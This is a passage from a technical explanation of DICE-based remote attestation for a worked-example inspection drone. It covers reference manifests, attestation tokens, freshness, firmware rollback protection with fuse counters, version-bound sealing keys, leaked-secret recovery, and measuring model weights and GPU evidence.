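Suppose two drones of the same model reply, and the policy requires debugging to be off for the operating system and the flight software. Drone A is the one from the earlier examples. Drone B runs the same software but has a different UDS, so all its keys are different.

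| Check | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 5e17, as issued | c904, as issued |
| Factory certificate | Root key signed 18b6 | Root key signed 7d20 |
| Boot loader | a3f0, matches | a3f0, matches |
| Operating system's certificate | 18b6 verifies it; key is 4fa2 | 7d20 verifies it; key is 31be |
| Operating system | 90cd, matches | 90cd, matches |
| Operating system's debug flag | 0, meaningful | 1, meaningful |
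| Flight software's certificate | 4fa2 verifies it; key is c635 | not appraised |
| Flight software | 2b77, matches | not appraised |
| Flight software's debug flag | 0, meaningful | not appraised |
| Signature on the nonce | c635 verifies it | not checked |
| Verdict | Accepted | Refused: operating system in debug mode |

Drone B's hashes are correct, and so are the signatures that the verifier checked before refusing it. A technician may have left the operating system's debugging console on after a repair. (An active hardware debug port would have stopped the drone from deriving its usual keys.) But anyone who can use that console may be able to change the flight software in memory after the operating system has measured it, and then 2b77 would no longer describe what is running. The cause of the refusal is worth sending with the verdict, because the operator can fix this drone by turning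 debugging off and restarting it.

### Where reference values come from

The verifier's table of good values has to come from someone who knows what the software should be. The Trusted Computing Group assigns this job to manufacturers and suppliers, who publish the values in signed files called *manifests*. They can put a manifest inside the device's factory certificate, but it can then list only the values known when the certificate is issued, which excludes later software releases. For a drone that receives updates, it makes more sense to publish manifests separately and put at most a web address for them in the certificate.

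Most of this work is converging on a format called the *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM). A reference value in CoRIM pairs a description of a component, such as its supplier and model, with its expected measurements, such as a version, a security version number and a digest. A verifier can look up a report's digest in the manifests or use the supplier, model and version to find the digest it should expect. It should also check that the value belongs to the right component, because otherwise the hash of a good camera program could pass as the hash of an operating system.

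CoRIM is not yet a finished standard. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, lists it as an IETF draft, and the Trusted Computing Group took comments in April and May 2026 on its own specification for using CoRIM with hardware components.

Manufacturers and verifiers also have to agree on how to compute a digest. A firmware file may include a signature block, padding or a settings area, so a hash of the whole file can differ from a hash of the code alone. The Trusted Computing Group expects the manufacturer's endorsements to describe the method.

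A manifest shows that the manufacturer approved a hash, but outsiders cannot use it to connect the hash to source code they can read. *Reproducible builds* can provide this connection. Developers set up their tools so that the same source code, compiler and settings always produce an identical file, bit for bit. An aviation authority could then have an independent laboratory compile the drone's operating system from source and compare the resulting hash with the one in the manifest. A match would rule out code inserted between the source and the released file, provided the compiler had not been compromised. It would not show that the source was free of bugs, and the method does not help when a supplier keeps its source secret.

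Manufacturers can publish bad values as well as good ones. An ordinary revocation list identifies certificates by serial number. Under the 2026 draft, an entry can instead contain a DiceTcbInfo structure, and the verifier rejects every certificate whose measurements match it. One entry could exclude a faulty flight software release across a fleet of five hundred drones.

The verifier may have no reference value for a component, either because the supplier never published one or because the manifest for a recent update has not arrived. It then cannot distinguish a new release from malware, because both produce unfamiliar hashes. It should report the component as unknown and let the relying party decide whether that is acceptable.

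The effect of an unknown component depends on where it sits. If the operating system is unknown, nothing it certified is reliable, so the verifier has no basis for judging the flight software. If only the camera's firmware is unknown, and the camera reports through its own chain, the verifier's other conclusions can still hold. A traffic service might then let the drone fly, while the power company declines to rely on its pictures.

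An operator can also record the hash that a component reports on its first day and use it as the reference value. The verifier will then detect any later change, but not a compromise that was already present on the first day.

### Tokens and evidence from several chips

The drone's certificates are created at boot, so they cannot contain a nonce that arrives hours later. Running software needs another format for the claims it signs on request. An *Entity Attestation Token* (EAT), which the IETF defines in RFC 9711, is a signed set of such claims.

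RFC 9711 defines many claims to choose from, so two suppliers could produce tokens with little in common. Industry groups therefore write profiles that fix the choices. The Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has published one called the *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*. It requires each token to contain four claims: a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, the debug status, an identifier for the profile and the measurements. The measurements follow the same layout as CoRIM reference values, so the verifier can compare the two almost field by field. For firmware, they can include a "journey" digest as well as the current one, much like the Caliptra register that accumulates measurements across updates.

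Other claims are optional, including the number of seconds since boot, the number of boots and the location of the manifests. The Open Compute Project regards these as useful background that a verifier typically cannot confirm. A supplier can also add up to five claims of its own, such as one about a learned model. The recommended limit for each of these is 100 bytes, enough for about two hashes.

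A token is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. The profile covers both devices in which a DICE chain measures that software and devices in which the verifier has to trust it without such a measurement. The verifier has to check the certificate for the token's signing key to find out which applies. This certificate may include a DiceTcbInfo extension, but the profile does not require one.

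Many devices contain several chips with separate firmware, and these chips need a way to request evidence from one another. The *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), from the industry standards body DMTF, lets one chip request another's certificates and obtain signed measurements in response to a nonce. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) specifies how to send DICE evidence in SPDM messages. The Open Compute Project also designed its tokens to be sent over SPDM, though other protocols can carry them.

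Suppose the drone's flight controller is a separate chip with its own DICE engine, and both it and the main computer support SPDM. The main computer receives the nonce 5e17 and passes it to the flight controller, which signs its own measurements together with the nonce. The main computer then sends both sets of evidence to the verifier, which appraises each chip's evidence separately, using that chip's root key and reference values.

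The main computer must pass the verifier's nonce to the flight controller and not substitute its own. Otherwise the verifier would have to trust the main computer that the flight controller's answer was new. A compromised main computer cannot forge the flight controller's signature, but it can leave the flight controller out of the report or forward the challenge to an uncompromised one in another drone. The verifier therefore needs a list of the parts this drone should contain and their identity keys. Even then, valid signatures from both chips do not prove that they are still in the same airframe.

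### How the verdict reaches the relying party

Birkholz and colleagues' two routings, the passport model and the background-check model, use the same appraisal but need different safeguards.

In the passport model, the verifier has to sign the verdict, because the drone that carries it might otherwise change "refused" to "accepted". The verdict also has to identify the drone's public key. When the drone arrives, the traffic service sends a fresh challenge and checks that the drone can answer with the matching private key, so a compromised drone cannot use a healthy drone's verdict. The verdict needs an expiry time too, because a drone that failed this morning's appraisal could otherwise present yesterday's successful verdict. The Trusted Computing Group allows a verifier to deliver the verdict inside a certificate, so the traffic service can receive it with the software it already uses for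 certificates.

In the background-check model, the drone never handles the verdict, so it cannot hide a bad result or reuse an old one. But the traffic service needs a working connection to the verifier when it makes each decision, and a busy or unreachable verifier can delay every flight. The verifier also learns which services each drone contacts and when.

The traffic service sees the full evidence in the background-check model unless the drone encrypts it for the verifier. In the passport model, the verdict can leave out the details. This matters because an attacker can use a list of exact firmware versions to choose which known flaws to try. The Trusted Computing Group leaves confidentiality on public networks to the protocol that carries the evidence.

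### Nonces, timestamps and counters

Genuine evidence can still be old, and the expiry dates in the drone's certificates do not help a verifier detect this. The verifier can judge freshness from a nonce, a timestamp or a counter.

A nonce does not require the drone to have a clock. The verifier knows when it generated the nonce, so it knows that any signature covering it was made later. This assumes that the drone can receive a message before it answers, that the verifier remembers which nonces are outstanding, and that nobody can predict them. If the next nonce were easy to guess, an intruder could have the healthy drone sign it in advance, then tamper with the drone and present the old signature when the challenge arrived.

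To use a timestamp, the drone adds the current time to its evidence and signs both. It can do this without waiting for a challenge and can send the same evidence to several verifiers. The method works only if the drone's clock agrees with the verifier's and an attacker cannot change it. Basic DICE hardware has no such clock, and an attacker can forge the unencrypted GPS signals that a drone might use to set its time. An attacker who briefly set the clock forward could collect evidence with a future date and present it as current when that date arrived.

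Each report carries a number from a counter that goes up with every report, and the verifier rejects any report whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted from that drone. The counter must keep its value through a power cut and never go backwards, and the verifier must store the last accepted number for every drone. A counter alone shows the order of reports but not their age. A drone could produce report 812 in the morning and not send it until evening, and the verifier would still accept it if the last report it had accepted was 811.

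Birkholz and colleagues describe a related method that does limit the age of evidence. A trusted service regularly sends a new *epoch identifier*, which may be a counter value, to drones and verifiers. Evidence that includes the current identifier must date from after that identifier's release. Only the service needs a clock, and one broadcast can serve a whole fleet. The drones and verifiers must all trust the service and receive its messages reasonably promptly. Because some messages arrive late, a verifier may also have to accept the previous identifier, which makes the estimate of age coarser.

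All of these methods date the signature or the report, but the measurements inside may be much older. If the drone booted at 6 a.m. and signs a nonce at 2 p.m., the new signature covers measurements that are eight hours old. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that evidence describe the period in which a change could have gone unnoticed, and leaves the verifier to decide whether that period is short enough. The optional uptime claim in an Open Compute Project token roughly indicates this period, if the verifier trusts the software that reported it.

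## Firmware rollback and security version numbers

*Rollback* means returning a device to an older software version that has a valid signature and a known vulnerability. A nonce doesn't prevent it, because the drone can sign a fresh nonce while running the old version.

Suppose release 4.2 of the inspection drone's operating system, with measurement 90cd and security version number (SVN) 7, has a flaw in its radio driver. The manufacturer fixes the flaw in release 4.3, which has measurement d1b8 and SVN 8, and the operator installs it. An intruder with access to the drone's flash memory then copies release 4.2 back and restarts the drone.

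Secure boot does not stop this, because the manufacturer's signature on release 4.2 is genuine. DICE does not stop it either, because the boot loader measures the old operating system correctly and derives e70b, the CDI for release 4.2 on this drone. The keys and certificates are therefore the same as before the update. The drone's evidence is accurate, and a verifier that still lists 90cd as a good value will accept it, even though the intruder can now exploit the radio flaw.

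To protect against rollback to release 4.2, either the boot code must refuse to start it or the verifier must reject its evidence. If only the verifier does so, the drone stays out of the substation's airspace, but the old software still runs and can open data stored on the drone.

A verifier can exclude release 4.2 and everything before it by requiring an SVN of at least 8. If it relies on a list of hashes instead, it has to remove every old value and avoid reloading them from an old manifest, whose signature is still valid too.

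### A minimum version in fuses

The boot code must read the lowest acceptable version from storage that an intruder cannot reset. Chip makers often use *fuses*, bits that a chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes the scheme for Caliptra and the chip around it. Each firmware component has a *current_svn*, which is the SVN of the running image, and a *min_svn*, which is held in fuses. The device rejects any image whose SVN is lower than the *min_svn*.

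In the specification's example, a device runs version 10 with a minimum of 7. The last column below shows what would happen if the manufacturer later raised the minimum to 10.

| SVN of the image | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | Rejected | Rejected |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Starts | Rejected |
| 10 | Starts | Starts |

With a minimum of 7, the operator can return to versions 7 to 9 if version 10 turns out to be faulty, but so can an intruder. The manufacturer therefore has to decide when it trusts version 10 enough to give up the older ones.

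This choice is available for the images of individual components, such as a separate controller on the chip. For Caliptra's own firmware and the chip's main manifest, however, the minimum rises when the boot code authenticates a version with a higher SVN, and it rises to that SVN. To keep rollback possible, the manufacturer would have to release a fix without raising the SVN, and verifiers would then need the digest to distinguish the fixed release from the faulty one.

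Only read-only boot code can burn the fuses, and only when a signed image requires it, so an intruder who takes over the running firmware cannot raise the minimum version and lock the device out of every available release. Each increase sets one more bit, so a power failure partway through cannot lower the minimum, and the device tries again at the next boot.

The number of fuses is limited. A 32-bit counter cannot go above 32, so a manufacturer that raised the minimum every month would run out in less than three years. The device would continue to enforce the last minimum, but it could not exclude any later release. CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare because a manufacturer does not have to raise the minimum with every new version. Other chips have longer counters, such as the 255-bit one in Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter*.

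Burning another fuse permanently disables rollback protection, so the device stops rejecting old images and stops raising its minimum SVN. The fuse is meant for development and manufacturing, and CHIPS Alliance says factories must never set it on production devices. If a production device does have it set, its keys will differ from those of a normal device, because Caliptra mixes the fuse's state into the first alias CDI. The image's SVN and the minimum SVN in the fuses go into the same CDI, so raising the minimum changes the alias keys even if the firmware stays the same.

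Checks on individual components are optional. If a component has no fuses assigned to it, the device logs a warning and skips the check, so an intruder might be able to roll back that component even though the rest of the chip is protected.

### Recovering from a bad update

Suppose release 4.3 fixes the radio flaw but makes the drone's compass unreliable near high-voltage lines. If the drone's minimum SVN is still 7, the operator can reinstall release 4.2 and accept the radio flaw temporarily. If the minimum is 8, release 4.2 will not start. The operator then has to wait for a new release with an SVN of at least 8, and the drone may be unusable until it arrives.

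The manufacturer can prepare for this by building a recovery release before it raises the minimum SVN. This would be release 4.2 with only the radio fix added, signed with SVN 8. The operator could then return to familiar firmware without reintroducing the vulnerability.

Attackers can also exploit rollback protection. MITRE's *MID 030*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, warns that an attacker who can forge an increase in the minimum version could leave a device inoperable. If the design waits for a secure completion message, an attacker who blocks that message can prevent the device from ever accepting its firmware and starting work. MITRE advises designers to consider carefully whether rollback protection suits their product. The case for using it is fairly strong for a drone that flies over substations, but the manufacturer should test the recovery route before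 burning any fuses.

### Sealing data to a version

While the minimum security version number is still 7, the drone can start release 4.2 again. With an ordinary sealing CDI, the old release could then read what release 4.3 stored.

Version-bound sealing keys prevent this with a one-way chain. Hashing the key for one version gives the key for the version before it:

K<sub>n−1</sub> = H(K<sub>n</sub>)

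In an example with three software versions and invented key values, the boot code derives K<sub>3</sub> = d94e from a device secret. It can then compute K<sub>2</sub> = H(d94e) = 3c07 and K<sub>1</sub> = H(3c07) = a852. It gives the running software only the key for that software's version.

| Running version | Key it receives | Older keys it can compute | Data it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | d94e | 3c07 and a852 | From versions 1, 2 and 3 |
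| 2 | 3c07 | a852 | From versions 1 and 2 |
| 1 | a852 | None | From version 1 |

Version 2 cannot read version 3's data, because it would have to find the input that hashes to 3c07. An intruder cannot relabel version 2 as version 3 either, because the boot code reads the version number from the signed image.

Caliptra has a chain like this. According to CHIPS Alliance, the boot code starts at the highest SVN the design supports and applies a one-way function once for each step down to the current version. If the maximum is 32, firmware with SVN 10 would receive the key after 22 steps. The starting secret also depends on whether debugging is locked, so unlocking it produces a different set of keys.

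Caliptra can change firmware without a full restart, and the chain then follows the lowest SVN that has run since the last full restart. If a device goes from SVN 10 to SVN 8 and back to SVN 10, it has only SVN 8's key until it fully restarts, because it cannot run the chain backwards to recover SVN 10's key.

Google describes a hardware function that gets the same result another way. It holds a secret seed and a maximum version, and produces a key for any version up to that maximum. The boot code sets the maximum to the version it is about to start, and later software cannot change it. In a layered device, the function keeps a separate maximum for each layer, and Google recommends support for at least eight.

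With either method, the old software can still read data sealed under an old key until the device reseals it under the new key. Version-bound keys also make it harder to recover from a bad update. If the operator goes back to release 4.2, the drone loses access to everything that release 4.3 sealed, and somebody may have to reload its radio keys.

### Android's rules for normal mode and virtual machines

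Google's *Android Profile for DICE* allows a certificate to list a component's mode as normal only if secure boot with anti-rollback protection is on. The device must also accept only production signing keys, have debugging off and boot from its usual storage. Since the mode goes into both of Google's CDIs, a phone without rollback protection gets different attestation and sealing keys from a phone in normal mode.

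The profile's security version must rise with every update that changes the code hash, so manufacturers don't have to judge which updates fix a security flaw. A release timestamp would meet this requirement, but it is far too large for a fuse counter that uses one bit per step.

Android applies a similar rule to virtual machines, which are separate guest systems on the phone. According to Google's *Updatable VM*, phones running Android 14 and earlier recorded hashes of a virtual machine's software at its first boot and then refused to run any other software in it. This blocked updates as well as rollbacks.

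From Android 15, a virtual machine can store a random secret in Secretkeeper, a service that runs in a more privileged part of the phone. It combines this secret with its sealing CDI to protect its data. Secretkeeper releases the secret only if the virtual machine's DICE certificates satisfy a stored policy:

- The root key and a value that identifies this particular virtual machine are the same as before.
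- Each layer has the same signing authority and the same mode.
- Each layer's security version is equal to or higher than the stored one.

The policy changes every time the virtual machine retrieves its secret. If the stored version is 7 and the virtual machine starts with version 9, it gets the secret and the stored version becomes 9. Nobody has to decide when to raise the minimum, and there are no fuses to use up. But version 8 can no longer get the secret, so the owner cannot try version 9 and then go back to version 8 without losing the data.

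An attacker who restored an old copy of Secretkeeper's database would also restore the old policies. Google's *Secretkeeper* therefore requires the service to detect such a change. The document does not require protection against deletion, so a compromised Android system might destroy the secrets even though it could not read them.

Google also had to close a gap between the old rollback checks and the new ones. The virtual machine's firmware skips its own rollback check when Android signals that Secretkeeper will provide the protection. On a phone without Secretkeeper, a compromised Android system could send that signal falsely, start an old, vulnerable image and steal the secrets. Google's *Include defer_rbp in the hidden input of DICE* fixes this by adding the signal to the hidden input. A false signal now produces different secrets, which cannot open the existing data.

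### Retiring a leaked CDI

Fuses protect only the device that contains them. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug to copy e70b, the operating system's CDI, while the drone is running release 4.2. The operator then installs release 4.3 and raises the minimum security version number to 8, so this drone can never start release 4.2 again.

The attacker can still put e70b on a laptop and use it to generate the private key that matches 4fa2. The boot loader's certificate for 4fa2 is not secret, so the laptop can present it and use the key to answer a verifier's challenge as if it were the drone running release 4.2, even though no device has rolled back. The update gave the real drone a new secret, but the old one remains useful to the attacker until verifiers refuse the old operating system.

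Besides replaying the drone's old state, an attacker who holds e70b can issue a certificate for flight software that isn't running anywhere, listing the newest measurement and SVN. A verifier that enforced a minimum SVN only for the flight software would accept that certificate, so the verifier has to enforce a minimum for every layer.

The lower the leak, the more the attacker can invent:

| Leaked CDI | What the attacker can claim | What the manufacturer must update | What verifiers must refuse |
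|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | The drone is running that release of the flight software | Flight software | The old flight software |
| Operating system | The drone is running the old operating system, with any flight software | Operating system | The old operating system |
| Boot loader | The drone is running the old boot loader, with any operating system and flight software | Boot loader | The old boot loader |

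If the boot loader's CDI leaks, refusing release 4.2 of the operating system does not help, because the attacker can certify release 4.3 instead. Only the boot loader's entry in the chain will be out of date. Updating the flight software does not help either, because it leaves e70b unchanged.

In the simplest DICE designs, retiring the old boot loader also requires revoking and replacing the drone's factory certificate. Google's design avoids this, so verifiers only have to reject the old boot loader's measurement. An update cannot fix a leaked UDS, because every later CDI depends on that secret.

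### How well phone makers prevent rollback

Rollback protection works only if manufacturers raise the counters. Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *Spill the TeA*, checked whether they do so for *trusted applications* on Android phones. These small signed programs run in a protected part of the processor and handle tasks such as fingerprint recognition and mobile payments. They are stored in the ordinary file system, so an attacker who controls Android can try to load an old copy into the protected part.

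The researchers collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. They extracted 35,541 trusted applications, counting each copy in each image, and worked out where the different formats store their rollback counters. They then searched conference talks, blogs and security bulletins for known vulnerabilities and matched 37 of them to the applications.

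The whole collection contained only 190 counter increases, all by Samsung. Of the 2,582 vulnerable copies identified, 265 could still load under a phone's newest firmware, affecting 29 of the 51 models. BeanPod, one of the four protected systems in the study, had no rollback counter in its application format, so a manufacturer using it could fix a flaw but could not use a counter to block the faulty version.

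When manufacturers did raise a counter to block a known flaw, they did so an average of 99 days after the public advisory. Samsung raised counters no later than the advisory on some older phones, an average of 245 days after it on a later group, and regularly on the Galaxy S21 and S22.

Busch and colleagues also tried old applications on four phones with recent firmware. All of them loaded except one, whose counter Samsung had raised. On two of the phones, they used an old flaw to take control of the loaded application. Removing an application from newer firmware did not help, because an attacker could still supply the discontinued copy.

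Raising a counter on only one model can put others at risk. After fixing a critical flaw in a copy-protection program, Samsung raised the program's counter on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone comparing firmware images could take the increase as a hint that the older code had a serious flaw, then look for phones that would still load it.

The study probably undercounts vulnerable applications, because it includes only publicly known flaws. Most of the 265 cases are also based on counters in firmware files rather than tests on phones, though the results from the four phones tested matched the counters. The figures describe phones from a few years ago and may not apply to drones. But they show that a manufacturer can have a rollback counter and still leave old versions usable, so an operator should ask when the counter has been increased as well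 as whether the device has one.

The counter that holds the minimum firmware version also needs protection. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a test on nine computers with built-in TPMs, which usually keep their data in external flash. When the researchers restored an old copy of that data, seven of the computers detected the change. The other two, AMD desktops whose flash chips lacked replay-protected counters, did not, though the researchers caution that these may not represent all AMD systems. The test rolled back TPM data, not firmware, but a minimum version kept in unprotected flash would have the same weakness.

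Small devices may have no rollback-resistant storage. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents KEYFORT, a design for updating protected programs on such devices. Without this storage, KEYFORT needs an outside counter service, or its protection lasts only while the version record is in working memory.

### Staged updates and offline drones

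A manufacturer with five hundred drones in the field would normally send release 4.3 to a few first, watch for faults, and then continue with the rest. Some drones will be in storage or working without a data link, and will miss the update for weeks.

The manufacturer and the traffic service could coordinate their minimum versions as follows:

| Stage | Minimum in updated drones | Accepted over open country | Accepted over a substation |
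|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty drones receive release 4.3 | 7 | SVN 7 or 8 | SVN 7 or 8 |
| All connected drones receive release 4.3 | 7 | SVN 7 or 8 | SVN 8 |
| Release 4.4 raises the minimum | 8 | SVN 8 | SVN 8 |

Release 4.4 also has SVN 8 because in this example it fixes no further security flaw. The fuses come last because blowing them is permanent, while a traffic service can reverse its policy in minutes. If release 4.3 proves faulty during the second stage, the manufacturer can return drones to release 4.2, and the traffic service can decide whether to allow them over substations again. If attackers are already using the radio flaw, or a CDI has leaked, the traffic service should refuse SVN 7 sooner, even though this will ground some drones.

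A drone that has been in storage for six weeks may return with SVN 7 during the third stage. The traffic service should refuse it clearance, but the update server must still serve it, or the drone could never reach an accepted version. Serving it is safe because the drone checks the update's signature and an impostor gains no authority by obtaining the firmware. The drone can skip release 4.3 and install 4.4 directly. With version-bound sealing, the new software can compute the key for SVN 7 and read the drone's old data.

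During the first two stages, a drone that missed the update and a drone that an intruder has rolled back can send identical evidence. A laptop with a leaked CDI can send the same evidence. Attackers can therefore exploit any grace period meant for offline drones.

The verifier can narrow this gap by recording the highest SVN it has seen from each drone. If a drone has only ever reported SVN 7, it may have been offline. If it reported SVN 8 last week and reports SVN 7 today, somebody has rolled it back or is impersonating it, and the verifier should refuse it unless the operator has announced a return to release 4.2. This check requires an identity key that stays the same across the update. It also fails for a drone that has been offline since before the update, because the verifier has no newer report to compare with an impostor's. The only protection for those drones is a fixed date after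 which the verifier rejects SVN 7.

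## Which components get measured, including the model

A measurement covers only the bytes that went into the hash, and designers choose which bytes to include. The inspection drone's evidence has so far consisted of three hashes, for the boot loader, the operating system and the flight software. An intruder who replaces the vision model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its output) changes none of these hashes, so the verifier will still accept the drone, even if the new model reports every cracked insulator as sound.

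### An inventory of the drone

The table lists the parts that can affect what the drone does or reports. So that the example covers prompts and plug-ins, suppose the drone also has a small language model that turns an operator's written instructions into a flight plan.

| Component | In the three-layer boot chain? | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader, operating system, flight software | Yes | Nothing to add |
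| Settings, such as the detection threshold | Only if a layer measures them | Put the values in the certificate |
| Flight controller | No, it is a separate chip | Its own DICE chain |
| Firmware in the camera, motors, radio and positioning module | No | Their own chains, or firmware that the main computer measures and loads |
| Maps and no-fly zones | No | A signature and a version number |
| The day's flight plan | No | The operator's signature |
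| Weights of both models | No | A hash or a hash tree |
| Standing prompt, the fixed instructions for the language model | No | A hash |
| Plug-ins, programs that the language model can call | No | A hash before loading |
| Files downloaded after startup | No | A hash before use, kept in a log |
| Changes that a model learns in the field | No | A measured update program and a log |

Attackers have reason to target the components that are left unmeasured. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) counts the firmware in a drone's sensors, motors and communications hardware among its exploitable software. It also notes that drone systems often keep flight paths and no-fly zones in databases, where an attacker could alter a route or disable a no-fly zone. The flight software would then work correctly but follow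 false data. Measurements made on the drone can't cover a database stored on a ground station.

Some peripherals have no permanent firmware and receive it from the main computer at every startup. The operating system can hash the firmware before sending it, which measures the peripheral's code without adding a root of trust to the peripheral. This works only if the peripheral has no other way to obtain code.

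For servers that run confidential models, NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires the attested boundary to include every component that can access unencrypted weights, prompts or responses. This rule is meant to protect secrets. A drone needs a broader rule because a faulty compass can steer it into a power line without access to any secret.

### Settings and prompts

A hash is a poor way to report settings that operators may legitimately change. Ten independent on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, and the verifier would need a reference value for each one it accepts. Reporting the settings themselves is easier, because the verifier can then check them against rules, such as requiring a detection threshold between 0.5 and 0.7.

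The configuration input in Google's DICE profile is 64 bytes long and can contain either the settings or a hash of them. If it contains a hash, the certificate must include the original data. The configuration may differ from one boot to the next.

The standing prompt is a fixed file, so an ordinary hash can measure it. Instructions that an operator types during a flight don't exist at boot, so the flight software can only record them as they arrive. A plug-in may also call a program on someone else's server. The drone can measure the plug-in's own code and the server's address, but the server's owner can change the program at that address at any time, so only attestation by the server itself would cover that program.

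### Which layer should measure the model

Either the operating system or the flight software could measure the vision model. Suppose the weights have the hash 8d13. The operating system could combine this with the flight software's hash before it derives the next secret:

CDI<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(e70b, H(2b77 || 8d13))

The operating system would then list 2b77 and 8d13 as separate entries in the flight software's certificate, so the verifier could tell which one had changed. An intruder who later took over the flight software could not alter that certificate. The drawbacks are that the operating system must measure the model before starting the flight software, and every new model gives the drone a new alias key.

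The flight software could instead hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the token it signs for the verifier. The drone could then switch models during a mission without changing its keys. But an intruder who controlled the flight software could put any hash in the token. If a model's errors could endanger people or equipment, it is safer for the operating system to measure it.

### Hashing a large model

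The time to hash a file is its size divided by the processor's hashing speed. The figures below are illustrations based on assumed speeds and an assumed two bytes per language model weight.

| Model | Size | Assumed hashing speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model on a microcontroller | 100 MB | 20 MB per second | 5 seconds |
| Vision model on the drone's main computer | 100 MB | 500 MB per second | 0.2 seconds |
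| Language model with 1 billion weights, on the same computer | 2 GB | 500 MB per second | 4 seconds |
| Language model with 70 billion weights, on a server | 140 GB | 2 GB per second | 70 seconds |

The drone has to read the model file from storage anyway. If its flash memory delivers 200 MB per second, reading the 2 GB model takes 10 seconds, and the computer can do most of the hashing while it waits for data. It should hash the copy in memory that the model will use, because somebody could change the stored file between two reads. The hash still does not protect the weights from later changes in memory.

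A *hash tree* lets the drone start before it has read the whole file. For the 2 GB model, the manufacturer would build the tree as follows:

1. Divide the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes, which gives 488,282 blocks, and compute a 32-byte hash of each.
2. Pack these hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block. This takes 3,815 blocks.
3. Hash those blocks and pack the results in the same way, which takes 30 blocks.
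4. Repeat once more. The 30 hashes fit into one block, and the hash of that block is the *root*.

The tree takes up about 16 MB, or 0.8% of the model's size. At boot, the drone measures only the 32-byte root. When it later reads a block of weights, it hashes the block, compares the result with the entry in the level above, and continues upwards to the root. This takes four hashes, or about 33 microseconds at the assumed speed, and less if the upper levels are already in memory and checked. The Linux feature dm-verity, which Google cites as the standard example, does this for read-only disks.

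An ordinary neural network uses nearly all its weights for every image, so the drone soon reads the entire file and a hash tree saves no hashing overall. A tree is more useful when the drone carries several models and needs only one on a given day. However, the drone checks each block only when reading it, so it may not detect an altered block until it is in the air. Before takeoff, the drone should therefore read every block of the models it plans to use.

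### Signed model manifests

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a description of the network's structure and, for a language model, a table that converts text into numbers. With *model signing*, the developer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, then signs it. The drone checks the signature, then checks each file against the manifest. It can also measure the manifest, which gives the verifier a single hash for the whole model.

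As with secure boot, a signature check accepts old releases, and it would also accept a model meant for another product. So the manifest needs a product name and version number, and the drone needs rollback protection for its models as well as its firmware. The verifier also needs to know which signing keys the drone accepts, because an intruder who could add a key could sign a different model.

The loader should refuse any file that the manifest does not list, because some model formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. A manufacturer that retrains somebody else's model has to sign a new manifest, because the original developer's hashes no longer match. The new manifest can include the original model's hash to record the new model's origin, but the hash alone does not prove it.

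### Evidence from a processor and a GPU

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Suppose the power company sends the drone's photographs to a larger model on a rented server with an NVIDIA GPU. The model runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a guest system that the server's main processor isolates from the server's owner. The company needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU.

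Intel (2026), which offers a service for checking both, says that a GPU is not a complete protected environment by itself and relies on the processor to control the data going in and out. The evidence builds up in stages:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine when it launches. At Verda, a cloud provider, this measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's startup options.
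2. The GPU starts and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU's driver, a program inside the virtual machine, exchanges keys with the GPU's firmware and opens an encrypted session.
4. The GPU signs its measurements together with a nonce. The signing key traces back to an identity key in the chip's fuses.
5. The verifier checks the processor's evidence and the GPU's evidence.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that programs can run on the GPU only after its attestation succeeds.

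The session in step 3 connects the two sets of evidence. The GPU's signature proves that a genuine GPU answered, but that GPU could be in another server. The verifier therefore trusts the driver to have opened its session with the GPU that signed the report, and uses the processor's measurement to check that the driver is the approved one. If the measurement leaves out the driver, both sets of evidence may be valid but describe different systems.

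Intel's service lets a customer submit evidence from up to eight GPUs at once and returns details for each, plus one overall result. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so the policy has to specify how many the server should have. Security also depends on the connections between GPUs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, data travels unencrypted between GPUs in the multi-GPU mode of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

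### What GPU attestation measures

NVIDIA checks six kinds of measurement against its reference values:

- fixed hardware configuration
- firmware, including the GPU's own startup firmware
- the state of the hardware after initialisation
- the GPU's settings and state while it runs
- small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed proprietary data, whose contents NVIDIA does not describe

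Neither the list nor Intel's sample result of June 2026 includes model weights. The sample result includes the GPU's identity, its debug status, whether secure boot is on, the driver and firmware versions, and the outcome of each certificate and measurement check. The result can therefore be completely successful regardless of which model the GPU is running.

Outsiders have few detailed specifications to work from, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieced together the design of the Hopper generation from patents, presentations and experiments on the one open-source component. The paper could not establish which of two security processors on the GPU produces the attestation report, but it concluded that this makes no difference to users.

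The processor's launch measurement usually misses the weights as well. *CoVE* (Sahita, Patra and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement for confidential virtual machines on RISC-V processors. The measurement covers the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory, but not memory added later, which starts out filled with zeros. A server that loads its model after launch puts the weights into this unmeasured memory.

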